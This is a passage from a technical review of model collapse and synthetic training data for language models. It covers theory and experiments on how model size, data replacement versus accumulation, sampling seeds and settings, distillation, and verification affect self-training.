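The reversal is consistent with a change from $m > n$ to $m < n$, but it doesn't show where the threshold lies. A transformer has no agreed counterpart of $m$ and $n$, because its weights aren't interchangeable and neighboring tokens aren't independent examples. The largest of the three sizes is also only 1.6 times the smallest. The "real" stories, BabiStories, were also synthetic, written by Mixtral 8x7B, so the experiment strictly shows what happens when text from a small model replaces text from a much larger one.

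### When synthetic data is incomplete instead of wrong

An older theory starts from a different defect. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, assumed that everything in the synthetic data is correct but that rare items are missing. Their items follow Zipf's law, under which the $i$th most common has a probability proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$. An item could be a word, a fact or a skill. The target model memorizes the items among its $T$ training examples and fails on all others. If the synthetic data contains only the $k$ most common items, then, leaving out constants,

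$$E \approx T^{-(\beta-1)/\beta} + k^{-(\beta-1)}$$

If $\beta = 1.5$ and $k = 10{,}000$, the second term is 0.01, and the first falls to that level at a million examples. Beyond that, more generated text helps very little.

Developers cut the tail deliberately when they sample only from the more likely tokens, but a source model also loses rare items because it learns from a finite sample. After $T_0$ training examples, it has learned roughly the $T_0^{1/\beta}$ most common items, which is 10,000 for a million examples. So in this theoretical model, unlimited output from a source trained on a million examples is only about as useful for training as a million original examples.

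Lowering the temperature thins the tail without cutting it. At a temperature of 0.7, the exponent $\beta$ in the synthetic data rises from 1.5 to about 2.1. A thousandfold increase in data then divides the error by 5, compared with 10 for real data. (The paper prints this condition the other way round, with a smaller exponent in the synthetic data, but its formula gives slower progress only for a larger one.)

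Limiting the target's capacity adds a third term, which falls as the model's embedding dimension (the length of the vector that represents each token) grows. The missing-tail term stays the same. A larger target therefore neither worsens nor repairs the loss of the tail, but it reduces other errors, so the missing items account for a larger share of the remaining error. Only a better source or a less restrictive sampling method can raise $k$.

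Under replacement, every generation adds another copy of the missing-tail term. If each generation uses the same amount of data, the error after $n$ generations is about $n + 1$ times the error on clean data.

Real data helps much more here than in *Strong Model Collapse*. If a share $\pi$ of the data is real, progress stalls for on the order of $k^\beta/\pi$ examples and then resumes. In the example above, with 1% real data, it resumes after about 100 million examples, about a million of them real. There is no permanent floor, because real examples fill gaps in the synthetic data without contradicting any of it. The recovery is weaker if the same input can have several correct outputs, as it usually can in language.

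Dohmatob and colleagues tested this account by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on WikiText-103, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, and then repeatedly fine-tuning on the previous model's output. More data helped less with each generation. This is one of the few tests of such a theory that used fine-tuning, but it covered only one model size. They also trained a transformer to find greatest common divisors, using answers from a source trained on 300,000 examples. The transformer's progress tapered off, and it never learned some divisors that a model trained on clean data did.

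*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) replaces regression with a simple statistical model of language. In this setting, training on synthetic data alone always leads to collapse, but mixing in real data can keep the trained model close to the original distribution if the amount of synthetic data is well chosen. The trained models make errors only because their samples are finite, so the analysis doesn't cover models too small to represent the data. Later theory has focused on systematic label errors, which more sampling can't average out.

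### Training order and model size under gradient descent

*Strong Model Collapse* analyzes the final fitted solution, not the path training takes to reach it. In *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, Li and Zou (2026) studied a single pass over the data with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each example. Their synthetic data pairs real inputs with labels from a biased source model.

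If real and synthetic examples arrive in random order, the error floor reappears, again proportional to the square of the synthetic share. If training uses all the synthetic examples before the real ones, the error goes to zero as both sets grow, even if the synthetic share is the same. The synthetic stage then affects only the starting point of the second stage, and enough real data can remove that effect.

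They represent model size with a random projection to $D$ features, all of whose weights the model trains. When training is long enough for the model to learn even its weakest feature, the error above the unavoidable noise behaves like

$$D^{1-a} + N^{-(1-1/a)} + p^2\left(1-D^{1-b}\right)$$

where $p$ is the synthetic share and $N$ is the total number of examples divided by its logarithm. The exponent $a$ describes how quickly the real signal fades from the strongest features to the weakest, and $b$ does the same for the mismatch. Both are greater than 1. As $D$ grows, the first term falls and the last rises toward $p^2$, so a larger model fits the real rule better and is also more exposed to the synthetic mistakes.

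Which effect is larger depends on where the mistakes are. The formula omits constants, but setting them all to 1 shows the pattern. If $a = b$, the total error falls with $D$ for any synthetic share below 100%. If $a = 2$, $b = 1.5$ and 90% of the data is synthetic, the error is lowest at a width of about 6 and rises at larger widths. Here the mismatch fades more slowly than the signal, so the fine detail that only a large model can learn is mostly wrong.

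Li and Zou tested the prediction on image classifiers and small language models. The classifiers ranged from 8 to 256 channels in the first layer, and a weak source of width 16 supplied the synthetic labels. Li and Zou measured the gap between training on 90% synthetic data and training on the same total amount of real data. The gap grew with model size, especially on large training sets.

The language models had 16.1, 30.0 and 51.1 million parameters. They were trained from scratch on WikiText-103, with synthetic text sampled from DistilGPT-2 at a high temperature of 1.5. The larger models again had wider gaps, but at small and intermediate amounts of training. This doesn't quite match the theory, whose floor should be clearest when data is plentiful. It also differs from the GPT-2 experiment, where larger models fell behind only after many tokens.

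The gap is also a flawed measure of harm because a model trained on 90% synthetic data sees only a tenth as much real data as the model it is compared with. If larger models gain more from additional real text, the gap would grow with model size even if the synthetic text neither helped nor harmed. Comparing models trained on equal amounts of real data would separate the effect of adding synthetic text from the effect of removing real text.

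Li and Zou did make that comparison for the smallest language model, training it first on synthetic text and then on a fixed amount of real text. Good synthetic text lowered the loss. Text from the corpus used in the size experiment also helped somewhat when there was enough of it. Very poor text, sampled at a temperature of 4, did harm that training on the real text didn't undo.

### What carries over to fine-tuning

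Fine-tuning on generated text usually reverses the favorable order, because the synthetic data comes last. The SGD model can describe this case too. Suppose a model begins with the correct real rule and then trains only on synthetic labels. After $N$ steps of size $\gamma$, its weight on a feature with variance $\lambda$ has moved, on average, the following fraction of the way to the synthetic rule:

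$$1-(1-\gamma\lambda)^N$$

After 100 steps, a strong feature with $\gamma\lambda = 0.01$ has moved 63% of the way to the synthetic rule, but a weak one with $\gamma\lambda = 0.0001$ has moved only 1%. A short run therefore changes mainly what is common in the data, though endless training would copy the synthetic rule completely. Since the extra features of a larger model are mostly weak, the warning that size amplifies collapse applies much less to brief fine-tuning. Real networks also change their features as they train, so this is at best a rough guide.

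Self-generated data is the special case where the synthetic rule is the model's own starting point. The average movement is then zero, which agrees with the canceling gradients in the language-model case. The model keeps its existing errors and adds sampling noise. *Strong Model Collapse* treats the target's width and the mismatch as separate quantities, but with self-generated data they change together, because a larger model is normally also a more accurate source.

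Li and Zou give an exact condition for when a synthetic stage helps, in a case with one weight. Let $e$ be the initial error in that weight, $\delta$ the mismatch, $\sigma_2^2$ the noise in the synthetic labels and $M$ the number of synthetic examples. Training on them before the real data helps only if

$$\delta^2 + \frac{\sigma_2^2}{M} < e^2$$

With a mismatch of 0.3 and a noise variance of 1, two synthetic examples are enough to help a model whose initial error is 1, but no number of them can help a model whose initial error is 0.1. A strong pretrained model therefore needs a better source of synthetic data than a weak one does. For fine-tuning, this effect of size seems more relevant than the width of a random projection.

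The interpolation threshold also looks different in fine-tuning. Schaffelder and Gatt's synthetic training sets contained roughly 2 to 4 million tokens, so full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model would adjust about 2,000 or more weights per training token. If weights and tokens can stand in for $m$ and $n$, then $m$ is far larger than $n$, and larger models should suffer less. The smaller loss they found in the 70-billion-parameter Llama after training on its own answers is consistent with this. It is only weak support, though, because they used LoRA, didn't train until the models fitted the data exactly, and changed the model that generated the data along with the model being trained.

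Pretraining usually uses more tokens than the model has parameters, and in this case theory predicts that larger models amplify collapse. However, a large pretraining study disputes the theory's predictions, which matters for the question of frontier systems.

Regression may also overstate the floor for language models. A linear model fits a compromise multiplier of 2.1 because nothing in an example shows which rule produced its label. A language model can often distinguish human from generated text by the opening words and continue each in its own style. With unlimited data and capacity, a model trained on 90% human and 10% synthetic documents would learn the mixture of the two distributions. It would give every human document at least 0.9 times its true probability, which adds at most about 0.105 to the document's negative log-probability, or about 0.0002 per token for a 500-token document.

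Real models have limited capacity, but a larger one should come closer to this ideal, so size would protect against collapse even with $m < n$. The argument relies on a bound that holds only if the fine-tuning set includes some human text.

These theories also leave out filtering, which most serious pipelines use. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) argue that scaling up with synthetic data requires verification, and they propose a proxy measure that correlates strongly with performance. In the regression formula, a verifier that halved both the synthetic share and the mismatch would cut the floor to an eighth. The verifier could also change which inputs remain, for example by keeping mostly easy problems. Both regression theories don't cover this effect because they assume that real and synthetic data have the same inputs.

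## Do larger language models collapse more slowly under repeated self-training?

One round of fine-tuning on its own answers raised the perplexity of Schaffelder and Gatt's 8-billion-parameter Llama on human text by a third, while the 70-billion-parameter version's barely changed. If every round changed perplexity by the same proportion, ten rounds would multiply the smaller model's by about 17 and leave the larger one's roughly unchanged. Only experiments that repeat the cycle can test whether the damage compounds like this. In these experiments, each model trains on text from a predecessor of the same size, so comparing sizes changes both the model that generates the text and the model that trains on it.

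The best-known experiment used a very small model. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, which has 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. They had it write continuations of passages from that text, fine-tuned the next model on the continuations, and repeated the cycle. In one version they kept none of the real text after the first round, and in another they kept 10%. Liu and Han (2026) recount in *Break Step* that repeated phrases appeared within ten generations.

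*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) closely followed this design in one arm of its experiment. OPT-125m generated a 128-token continuation for each passage, and these continuations replaced all the training text at every round. Perplexity on real test text rose rapidly over ten rounds. Replacing 10% of the generated text with real text at each round reduced this increase.

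Both groups generated text with beam search, which tracks the five most probable partial continuations and outputs the best one. Beam search makes no random draws, so each round trains the model on its most predictable writing. These conditions are harsher than those in most practical pipelines, which sample their text. Later work also showed that the outcome depends heavily on whether the experimenter keeps the older data.

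### How errors add up across rounds

Each round of self-training adds two kinds of error. Sampling error arises because the training set contains a finite number of texts. Approximation error arises because the model can't represent the distribution of those texts exactly. Larger models should have less approximation error.

How these errors combine depends on the data regime. In the earlier regression example, error grows without limit under replacement but levels off under accumulation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) considered a third regime to check whether error levels off only because later models get more data. In this regime, the training set grows as fast as under accumulation but contains only the latest model's output.

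In that regime, the $n$th model trains on $n$ times as much text as the first. This divides its new sampling error by $n$, but the model still inherits all of its predecessor's error. After $n$ fits, the total error is $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots + 1/n$ times the first model's, or 2.9 times after 10 fits and 5.2 times after 100, and it grows without limit. Extra data slows this growth, but stopping it requires training on the older data as well.

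Variety behaves in a similar way. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) analyzed a model that is only a bell curve. Each round fits a mean and a variance to $n$ points, then draws $n$ new points for the next round. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance eventually shrinks to zero if the new points replace the old ones. Each refit multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but the product of many such factors tends to shrink, because a variance that has halved must double to recover. With 100 points per round, the typical variance after 100 rounds is about 36% of the original.

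Under accumulation, Kazdan and colleagues proved that the expected variance instead settles at

$$\sigma_0^2\,\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})}{\pi/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the original variance. This is 84% of the original with 10 points per round and 98% with 100.

None of these formulas includes model size. A larger model might add less error per round, but under replacement the error would still grow without limit, though more slowly. Under accumulation, the error would stay bounded for both larger and smaller models. Over enough rounds, whether data is replaced or accumulated should therefore matter more than the number of parameters.

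### Language models under the two regimes

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested this with a GPT-2 model of 9 million parameters and Llama 2 models of 12, 42 and 125 million. They pretrained a new model from scratch at each round, starting with TinyStories, a collection of simple stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. At every size, cross-entropy (the logarithm of perplexity) on held-out stories rose under replacement and stayed level or fell under accumulation. When they used only synthetic data but let the amount grow, performance still degraded, though more slowly, as the regression example predicts.

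In these pretraining runs, even the original stories had been written by language models. Kazdan and colleagues studied supervised fine-tuning, using Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Their real data was HelpSteer2, Nvidia's set of instructions and responses. Each round used about 12,500 examples under replacement and added about that many under accumulation. Over ten rounds, cross-entropy on real test data rose under replacement for all three models. Accumulation prevented this rise, even though only a tenth of the last training set was real.

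Kazdan and colleagues also tested the accumulate-subsample regime, in which each model trains on a fixed-size sample from the growing pool. The error on real data was higher than under full accumulation but lower than under replacement, and it typically leveled off. This makes sense because a fixed-size sample doesn't reduce a model's own sampling error, but the older data in it keeps the previous model's error from carrying over in full. They found the same ordering in language-model pretraining, linear regression and two simpler statistical settings.

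Both groups found that the regime had the same effect at every size they tested, but that doesn't show whether larger models deteriorate more slowly under replacement. The Gemma experiment looks well suited to answering this because it used three sizes from one family, but its data have a problem.

### Repeated texts in the 27B experiment

A seed is a starting value that fixes the sequence of random numbers a program uses to sample text. Liu and Han found that vLLM, a program for running language models, can give every prompt in a batch the same random numbers when the user applies one seeded setting to the whole batch.

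vLLM draws a random number $x$ for each token in the vocabulary, from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and outputs the token with the highest ratio of probability to draw. Each output on its own is a correct sample from the model. But when all prompts share the draws, a token with probability $p$ and draw $x$ appears in approximately this share of the batch:

$$w_x(p) = e^{-x(1-p)/p}$$

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.1 after every prompt and its draw is 0.05. It appears in about 64% of the texts instead of 10%. If fine-tuning moves the model's probability halfway from 10% to 64% and the next round reuses the seed, the token appears in 92% of the texts, and in 97% a round later. With separate draws for each text, it would stay near 10%. This example is simplified to one token at one position, but it shows how a chance draw can grow into a phrase that spreads through the whole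 data set.

Liu and Han repeatedly trained base models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on the models' own continuations of Wikipedia passages, replacing the training data each round. They measured diversity as the share of four-word sequences that were unique. When they used one random seed for all prompts and rounds, diversity in seven models fell from about 0.98 to between 0.05 and 0.38 within three rounds. When each prompt had its own seed, all seven stayed at 0.98 or above. In the two models they tested most fully, changing the shared seed every round also prevented most of the loss. The fast loss of diversity therefore required a seed that was both shared across prompts and reused across rounds.

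Parameter count poorly predicted how quickly a model lost diversity under the reused seed. Across 13 models, the rank correlation between size and remaining diversity, calculated from Liu and Han's figures, is about −0.36. That would mean larger models lost diversity slightly faster, but 13 models are too few to distinguish a correlation this weak from chance. Model family doesn't explain the differences well either, since SmolLM2-1.7B kept a diversity of 0.97 while SmolLM3-3B fell to 0.33. Liu and Han leave open which property of a model determines its response.

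The runs with separate seeds are better evidence about self-training itself. Over three rounds, GPT-2 Large's perplexity on the output of five of the eight models rose by between 33% and roughly 100%. The other three models (Granite-3.3-2B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B) became incoherent, although their four-word sequences stayed varied. All three models with at least 3 billion parameters remained coherent, compared with two of the five smaller ones. Size might explain this, but if three of the eight models had failed at random, there would have been an 18% chance that all three were among the five smaller ones.

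Liu and Han then examined the sampling script that Kazdan and colleagues had released. Each call sends 64 identical empty prompts and generates 64 continuations of each, using the same seeds for every prompt, so it produces 64 different texts, each repeated 64 times. In the released data for one round of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, three quarters of the rows are texts that occur 54 to 60 times. In a set of 12,500 rows, those three quarters would contain about 165 different texts.

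So few texts would make each round's sampling error much larger than the data set's nominal size suggests. Liu and Han don't claim that this caused the reported collapse, and a model can also repeat itself without a shared seed. The benefit of accumulation probably doesn't depend on the fault, since the error stayed bounded despite the copies. But the fault makes it hard to interpret the speed of deterioration under replacement and any difference between the three sizes. Shumailov and colleagues' result doesn't have this problem, because beam search uses no random draws.

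### Experiments that compare sizes

Hodel and West trained OPT-125m and OPT-350m with the same recipe, first on real text and then, in later rounds, only on each model's own output. The larger model had lower perplexity after the first round, but its perplexity on real text rose more steeply in later rounds, so by this measure it collapsed faster.

The result changed when Hodel and West gave each of 16 models a different sixteenth of the original text, pooled what the models wrote, and divided the pool among them for the next round. The 350-million-parameter models then had lower perplexity than the 125-million-parameter ones in every round. After ten rounds, the best number of models was 4 at the smaller size and 16 at the larger.

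Their explanation is that training text helps a model if it is closer to real text than the model's own distribution is, and harms it if it is further away. A larger model learns more from the text in both cases. The output of a single deteriorating model eventually becomes harmful, while a pool from 16 models can contain material that each of them has lost. The explanation agrees with the earlier GPT-2 experiment by Dohmatob and colleagues, in which larger target models did worse than smaller ones on poor synthetic data. Splitting the data also gives each model a sixteenth as much text to train on, which may limit the damage, though Hodel and West report that sample size alone can't account for all the differences.

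In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, Liu (2026) tested three sizes of Pythia model (410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters), along with GPT-2 and OPT-1.3B. In each generation, each model wrote 3,000 texts and trained only on them. Liu tracked 17 features of the output over 11 generations and ranked them by structural depth, the number of nested grammatical relations each feature requires. Words such as "however" have depth 0, questions and passives depth 2, and subjunctives depth 3.

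In GPT-2, connectives more than doubled in frequency, while question marks fell by 92% and passives by 56%. The model's perplexity on its own output fell from 41 to 13, which might look like an improvement if considered alone. Across all five models, deeper features tended to decline faster, and depth predicted the decline better than initial frequency did. A control run on human text did not show this pattern.

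Liu writes that this pattern strengthens with model size, but the Pythia results don't support a steady trend. The correlation between depth and decline was 0.61 for the 410M model, 0.50 for the 1.4B and 0.71 for the 2.8B. Each correlation is based on only 17 features, and leaving out just one of them, parentheses, raises the 1.4B model's correlation to 0.68.

The correlation measures how well depth predicts which features decline most, so a higher correlation also doesn't mean faster decay. Larger models did better on subjunctives, whose frequency fell by 71% in the smallest Pythia and 44% in the middle one but rose by 4% in the largest. Depth-0 features, however, grew most in the largest model, by an average of 345%, compared with 252% in the smallest. The study's results on whether size slows the change are therefore mixed.

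Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues (2024), in *Learning by Surprise*, covered a wider range of sizes, from Qwen3-0.6B to Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. They trained each model for ten rounds on 1,000 of its own texts. Half of every text was a fixed human-written prompt, which made the test milder than training on generated text alone. In Llama2-7B, output entropy, a measure of variety, fell by about 7.5%. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell by about 23% relative to its starting value.

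Gambetta and colleagues describe the results for the other three models as similar. So a model more than ten times the size of the smallest still deteriorated, but any difference in speed can't be attributed to size alone, because the 0.6B model comes from a different family.

They also found that training on the least surprising documents worsened the deterioration, and that selecting the most surprising ones from a mixed pool of human and generated text reduced it. Wu and colleagues prevented forgetting by doing the apparent opposite, dropping high-perplexity tokens, but the two results concern different kinds of harm. Familiar text changes a model little in one round, but over many rounds it can keep reinforcing what the model already tends to produce. Selecting surprising documents may also work partly because it picks out human text, which has higher perplexity.

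### The effect of sampling settings

Sampling settings can change the amount of damage from self-training and its apparent direction, even when model size is fixed. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on its own output for nine rounds at different temperatures and top-p settings. He then measured the vocabulary of text generated with the same settings each time, and perplexity on a held-out novel.

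At temperature 1 with no top-p cut, the final model used 43% fewer different words than at the start, and its perplexity on the novel was 3.8 times its starting value. With a top-p of 0.8, it used 95% fewer different words and perplexity rose 22-fold. At temperature 1.5 with no top-p cut, it used three and a half times as many different words, but perplexity rose 110-fold. A model's vocabulary can therefore grow while its predictions of human text get much worse.

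Diversity measures can also give conflicting results. In the first of these runs, the model lost rare words, which made its output less diverse. But it also used the most common words less often, which cut the chance that two randomly chosen words from its output were the same by almost half, so by that measure the output was more diverse.

The fine-tuning method matters too. At temperature 1, GPT-2 used fewer distinct words after full fine-tuning but more after LoRA. Someone comparing a small model trained with full fine-tuning to a large one trained with LoRA could easily mistake this difference for an effect of model size.

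### How far the comparisons go

The table lists the experiments with the sizes they covered. "Replacement" includes designs in which part of each text is a human prompt.

| Study | Model sizes (parameters) | Regime | Main measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | OPT 125M | replacement, with 0% or 10% real data | perplexity on real text | one size only |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | GPT-2 9M; Llama 2 12M, 42M, 125M | replacement and accumulation | cross-entropy on held-out stories | error rises at every size under replacement and at none under accumulation |
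| Kazdan and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, 9B, 27B | replacement and accumulation | cross-entropy on real data | same pattern at all three sizes, but with many repeated texts in the 27B data |
| Hodel and West | OPT 125M, 350M | replacement | perplexity on real text | larger model deteriorates faster alone, but does better in a group of 16 |
| Gambetta and colleagues | Qwen3 0.6B; Llama2 7B; Mistral 7B; Llama3 8B | replacement | entropy and HellaSwag accuracy | both measures fall in all four models |
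| Liu and Han | 13 models, 1B to 4B | replacement | unique four-word sequences | no clear order by size; fast loss needs a shared, reused seed |
| Liu | GPT-2 124M; OPT 1.3B; Pythia 410M, 1.4B, 2.8B | replacement | frequency of 17 language features | no steady trend with size |
| Srivastava | mainly GPT-2 124M | replacement | word diversity and perplexity on real text | sampling settings change the direction and amount of damage |

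The largest model in these experiments is the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Srivastava cites work by Nakamura and colleagues (2026) on repeated training in larger models, so it may not be the largest anyone has tested. Apart from the Gemma models, no model in the table exceeds 8 billion parameters.

Four of the studies compare sizes within a family, using Llama 2, Gemma 2, OPT and Pythia. None fully isolates the effect of size. Hodel and West come closest in a single-model setting, where the larger model did worse. But their two models are both tiny by current standards and differ in size by a factor of less than three, so the result isn't enough to conclude that larger models generally collapse faster. The other studies don't establish that larger models collapse more slowly.

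Using the same recipe at every size doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. In single-round experiments, Wu and colleagues found that the learning rate strongly affects forgetting, and a rate that suits a small model may be too high or too low for a large one. A better test would tune the learning rate separately for at least three sizes of one family, give every prompt its own seed, and measure perplexity on human text after each round. Running it under both replacement and accumulation would show whether size still matters when the real data stays in the pool.

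## When do small and large models gain ability from generated data?

Developers routinely use generated text to make models better at mathematics and programming, even though repeated training on unselected output damages a model. This works only if the text contains something the target model lacks. A stronger source model can supply it, because its answers include solutions that the target would rarely or never find. The target can also write the answers itself if a check, such as a software test, a proof checker or a known answer, selects the ones that succeed. Without a stronger source or a check, the target learns from its own unfiltered samples, and the gradients average to zero.

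A small model has more to learn from a stronger model but may not be able to follow its reasoning. A large model has few stronger models to learn from, but it succeeds more often on its own, so more of its outputs pass a check and can be used for training.

### Learning from a stronger source

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's output. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large example by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The stronger model, R1, is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters, and it writes out long reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models, without reinforcement learning, on 800,000 samples generated with R1. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in a single attempt on two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH-500), a science test (GPQA) and a programming test (LiveCodeBench).

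| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 (the source) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Scores rose with size in both families. How far a small model fell short of R1 depended on the task. The 1.5B model reached 86% of R1's score on MATH-500 but only 26% of R1's score on LiveCodeBench. The comparison leaves out the models' scores before distillation, so it doesn't show how much each one gained.

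Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, compared training sets directly. They had four models write solutions to 7,500 problems from the MATH collection. To compare long and short reasoning traces, they used two models of the same size, QwQ-32B-Preview for the long traces and Qwen2.5-32B for the short ones. To compare source models of different sizes, they used Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-3B. The table shows the average score on five mathematics benchmarks after fine-tuning.

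| Target | Short traces | Long traces | 3B source | 72B source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 19.5 | 15.8 | 18.5 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.1 | 32.5 | 31.2 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5 | 35.2 | 25.1 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 54.3 | 59.2 | 49.9 | 52.9 |
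| Qwen2.5 32B | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3 | 58.2 | 53.3 | 57.6 |

Long traces gave worse results than short ones for all five targets of 3B or smaller, and better results for all five targets of 7B or larger. The larger source began to outperform the smaller one at a smaller target size, between 1.5B and 3B. Some of these differences are too small to mean much. AIME has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer moves the five-test average by 0.7 points.

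For the 3B Qwen, the small source was the model itself, and its own selected solutions were as useful to it as those of a model 24 times its size.

The small models did worse after training on long traces than after training on the alternative set, but this doesn't show that long traces made them less able than before. The 1.5B model trained on R1's output suggests that a small model can learn a great deal from long reasoning, given 800,000 samples instead of 7,500 problems. The two experiments also used different sources, so the amount of data may not fully explain the difference in results.

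Model size also seems to be a proxy for knowledge. Li and colleagues found that long traces put a 1.5B Qwen specialized in mathematics at a much smaller disadvantage than the general 1.5B model. The disadvantage was larger for base models, which haven't had instruction tuning. Mixing long and short traces also helped. A 3B Qwen trained on one part long traces to four parts short ones scored 45.9, compared with 40.3 when trained only on long traces and 43.4 when trained only on short ones.

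### When a source is too strong

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, found a similar limit in pretraining. They trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters to match a source's full next-token probabilities, which contain more information than sampled text. They measured cross-entropy on real text and fitted a law of the form

$$L_{\text{target}} = L_{\text{source}} + h\left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

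Here $N$ is the target's number of parameters, $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on, and the other letters in the brackets are fitted constants. The second term measures how far the target falls short of imitating the source. The factor $h$ increases as the source improves, because a better source is harder to imitate. Improving the source therefore lowers the first term and raises the second. Past some point, the second term rises by more than the first falls, and the target gets worse.

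The source's parameter count affects the target only through the source's loss, so a small, well-trained source can help the target as much as a larger one with the same loss. Larger targets also learn best from stronger sources, which fits the results on reasoning traces, where larger targets could make better use of stronger sources. Busbridge and colleagues emphasize that the limit comes from a gap in learning capacity, and that a difference in size is only one case of such a gap. Their law describes pretraining, so its constants don't give the limit for fine-tuning on generated solutions.

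They also found that ordinary training on real text always catches up with distillation when there is enough data. Distillation has the advantage when data is limited, as it usually is in fine-tuning.

### When the target writes its own data

Whether a text contains anything new depends on the model that trains on it. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the Llama 3 models, the 405B model did not gain from training on its own unchecked output, but smaller Llama models did. The 405B model generated the data in both cases, so the difference came from the models being trained. Meta checked generated data when it could do so easily. For one tool-use data set, it removed around 30% of the examples because the calls would not run or had formatting problems.

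More recent work shows that a model can sometimes learn from its own reasoning. *$\pi^2$* (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (20.9 billion total parameters) on its own reasoning about questions over long documents. At low reasoning effort, the model's average score rose from 38.0 to 42.4, as high as after training on the output of larger models. At high effort, it didn't improve, according to the paper because the reasoning patterns were not new to the model at that setting. The model seems to have learned to do at low effort what it could already do at high effort, which agrees with the Llama result.

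When generated answers are checked for correctness, the benefit of training on them depends on how often the model being trained can produce a correct one. Suppose the model samples eight answers to each problem and only the correct ones are kept. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time produces at least one correct answer with probability $1 - 0.8^8$, or about 83%. For a model that succeeds 2% of the time, the probability is about 15%, and it would need about 88 samples to reach 83%. This is one reason a larger model can benefit from a procedure that fails on a small one.

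An imperfect check widens the difference. The next table assumes a check that accepts every correct answer and also 10% of the wrong ones.

| Success rate | At least one of eight correct | Accepted answers that are correct | Gain from selection | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 17% | 15 points | 15% |
| 20% | 83% | 71% | 51 points | 64% |
| 90% | nearly 100% | 99% | 9 points | 89% |

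If a model succeeds only 2% of the time, five out of six accepted answers are still wrong, so it would train mostly on mistakes. A model that already succeeds 90% of the time gets data with very few errors but has little room to improve.

Reinforcement learning with a check has a similar weakness. DeepSeek's method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and rewards each answer relative to the group's average. If all the answers are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. In groups of 16, this would happen 72% of the time at a 2% success rate and 3% of the time at 20%.

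*DeepSeek-R1* reports that early attempts with a 7B model and a mixture-of-experts model of 16 billion total parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, while models with at least 32 billion parameters did improve. But DeepSeek later applied reinforcement learning to a 7B Qwen model specialized in mathematics, which then solved 22.3% of the AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. As in Li and colleagues' experiment, knowledge of the subject partly made up for small size.

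A model can gain more from training on a stronger model's outputs than from training on its own checked attempts. The 32B Qwen model scored 47.0 on AIME after extensive reinforcement learning and 72.6 after distillation from R1. The developer of the strongest available model can't use distillation this way because there is no stronger model to learn from.

### Does the ability to check grow with size?

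Many tasks have no test or known answer, so researchers have also asked models to judge their own work. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, sampled 128 answers per problem, had the same model score them, and kept the answers with high scores. If $a$ is the accuracy before this selection and $a'$ the accuracy after it, then for a single problem

$$\text{gap} = a' - a, \qquad \text{relative gap} = \frac{a' - a}{1 - a}$$

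These are the last two columns of the table above. Song and colleagues call the first quantity the generation-verification gap. In the checks where a model reasoned about an answer before scoring it, the relative gap on mathematics problems rose steadily with the logarithm of pretraining computation, which depends on both model size and the amount of training text. The absolute gap showed no such trend.

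The relative gap can rise with model size even if larger models are no better at checking. In the table, it rises from 15% to 89% although the check never changes, because a better generator gives the check more correct answers to find. Song and colleagues provide better evidence with an experiment in which one model checked another's answers. For a fixed generator, the gap grew with the capability of the checker. It shrank when the generator improved and the checker stayed the same, because the remaining mistakes were harder to spot.

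The minimum size for self-improvement depended on the task and the check:

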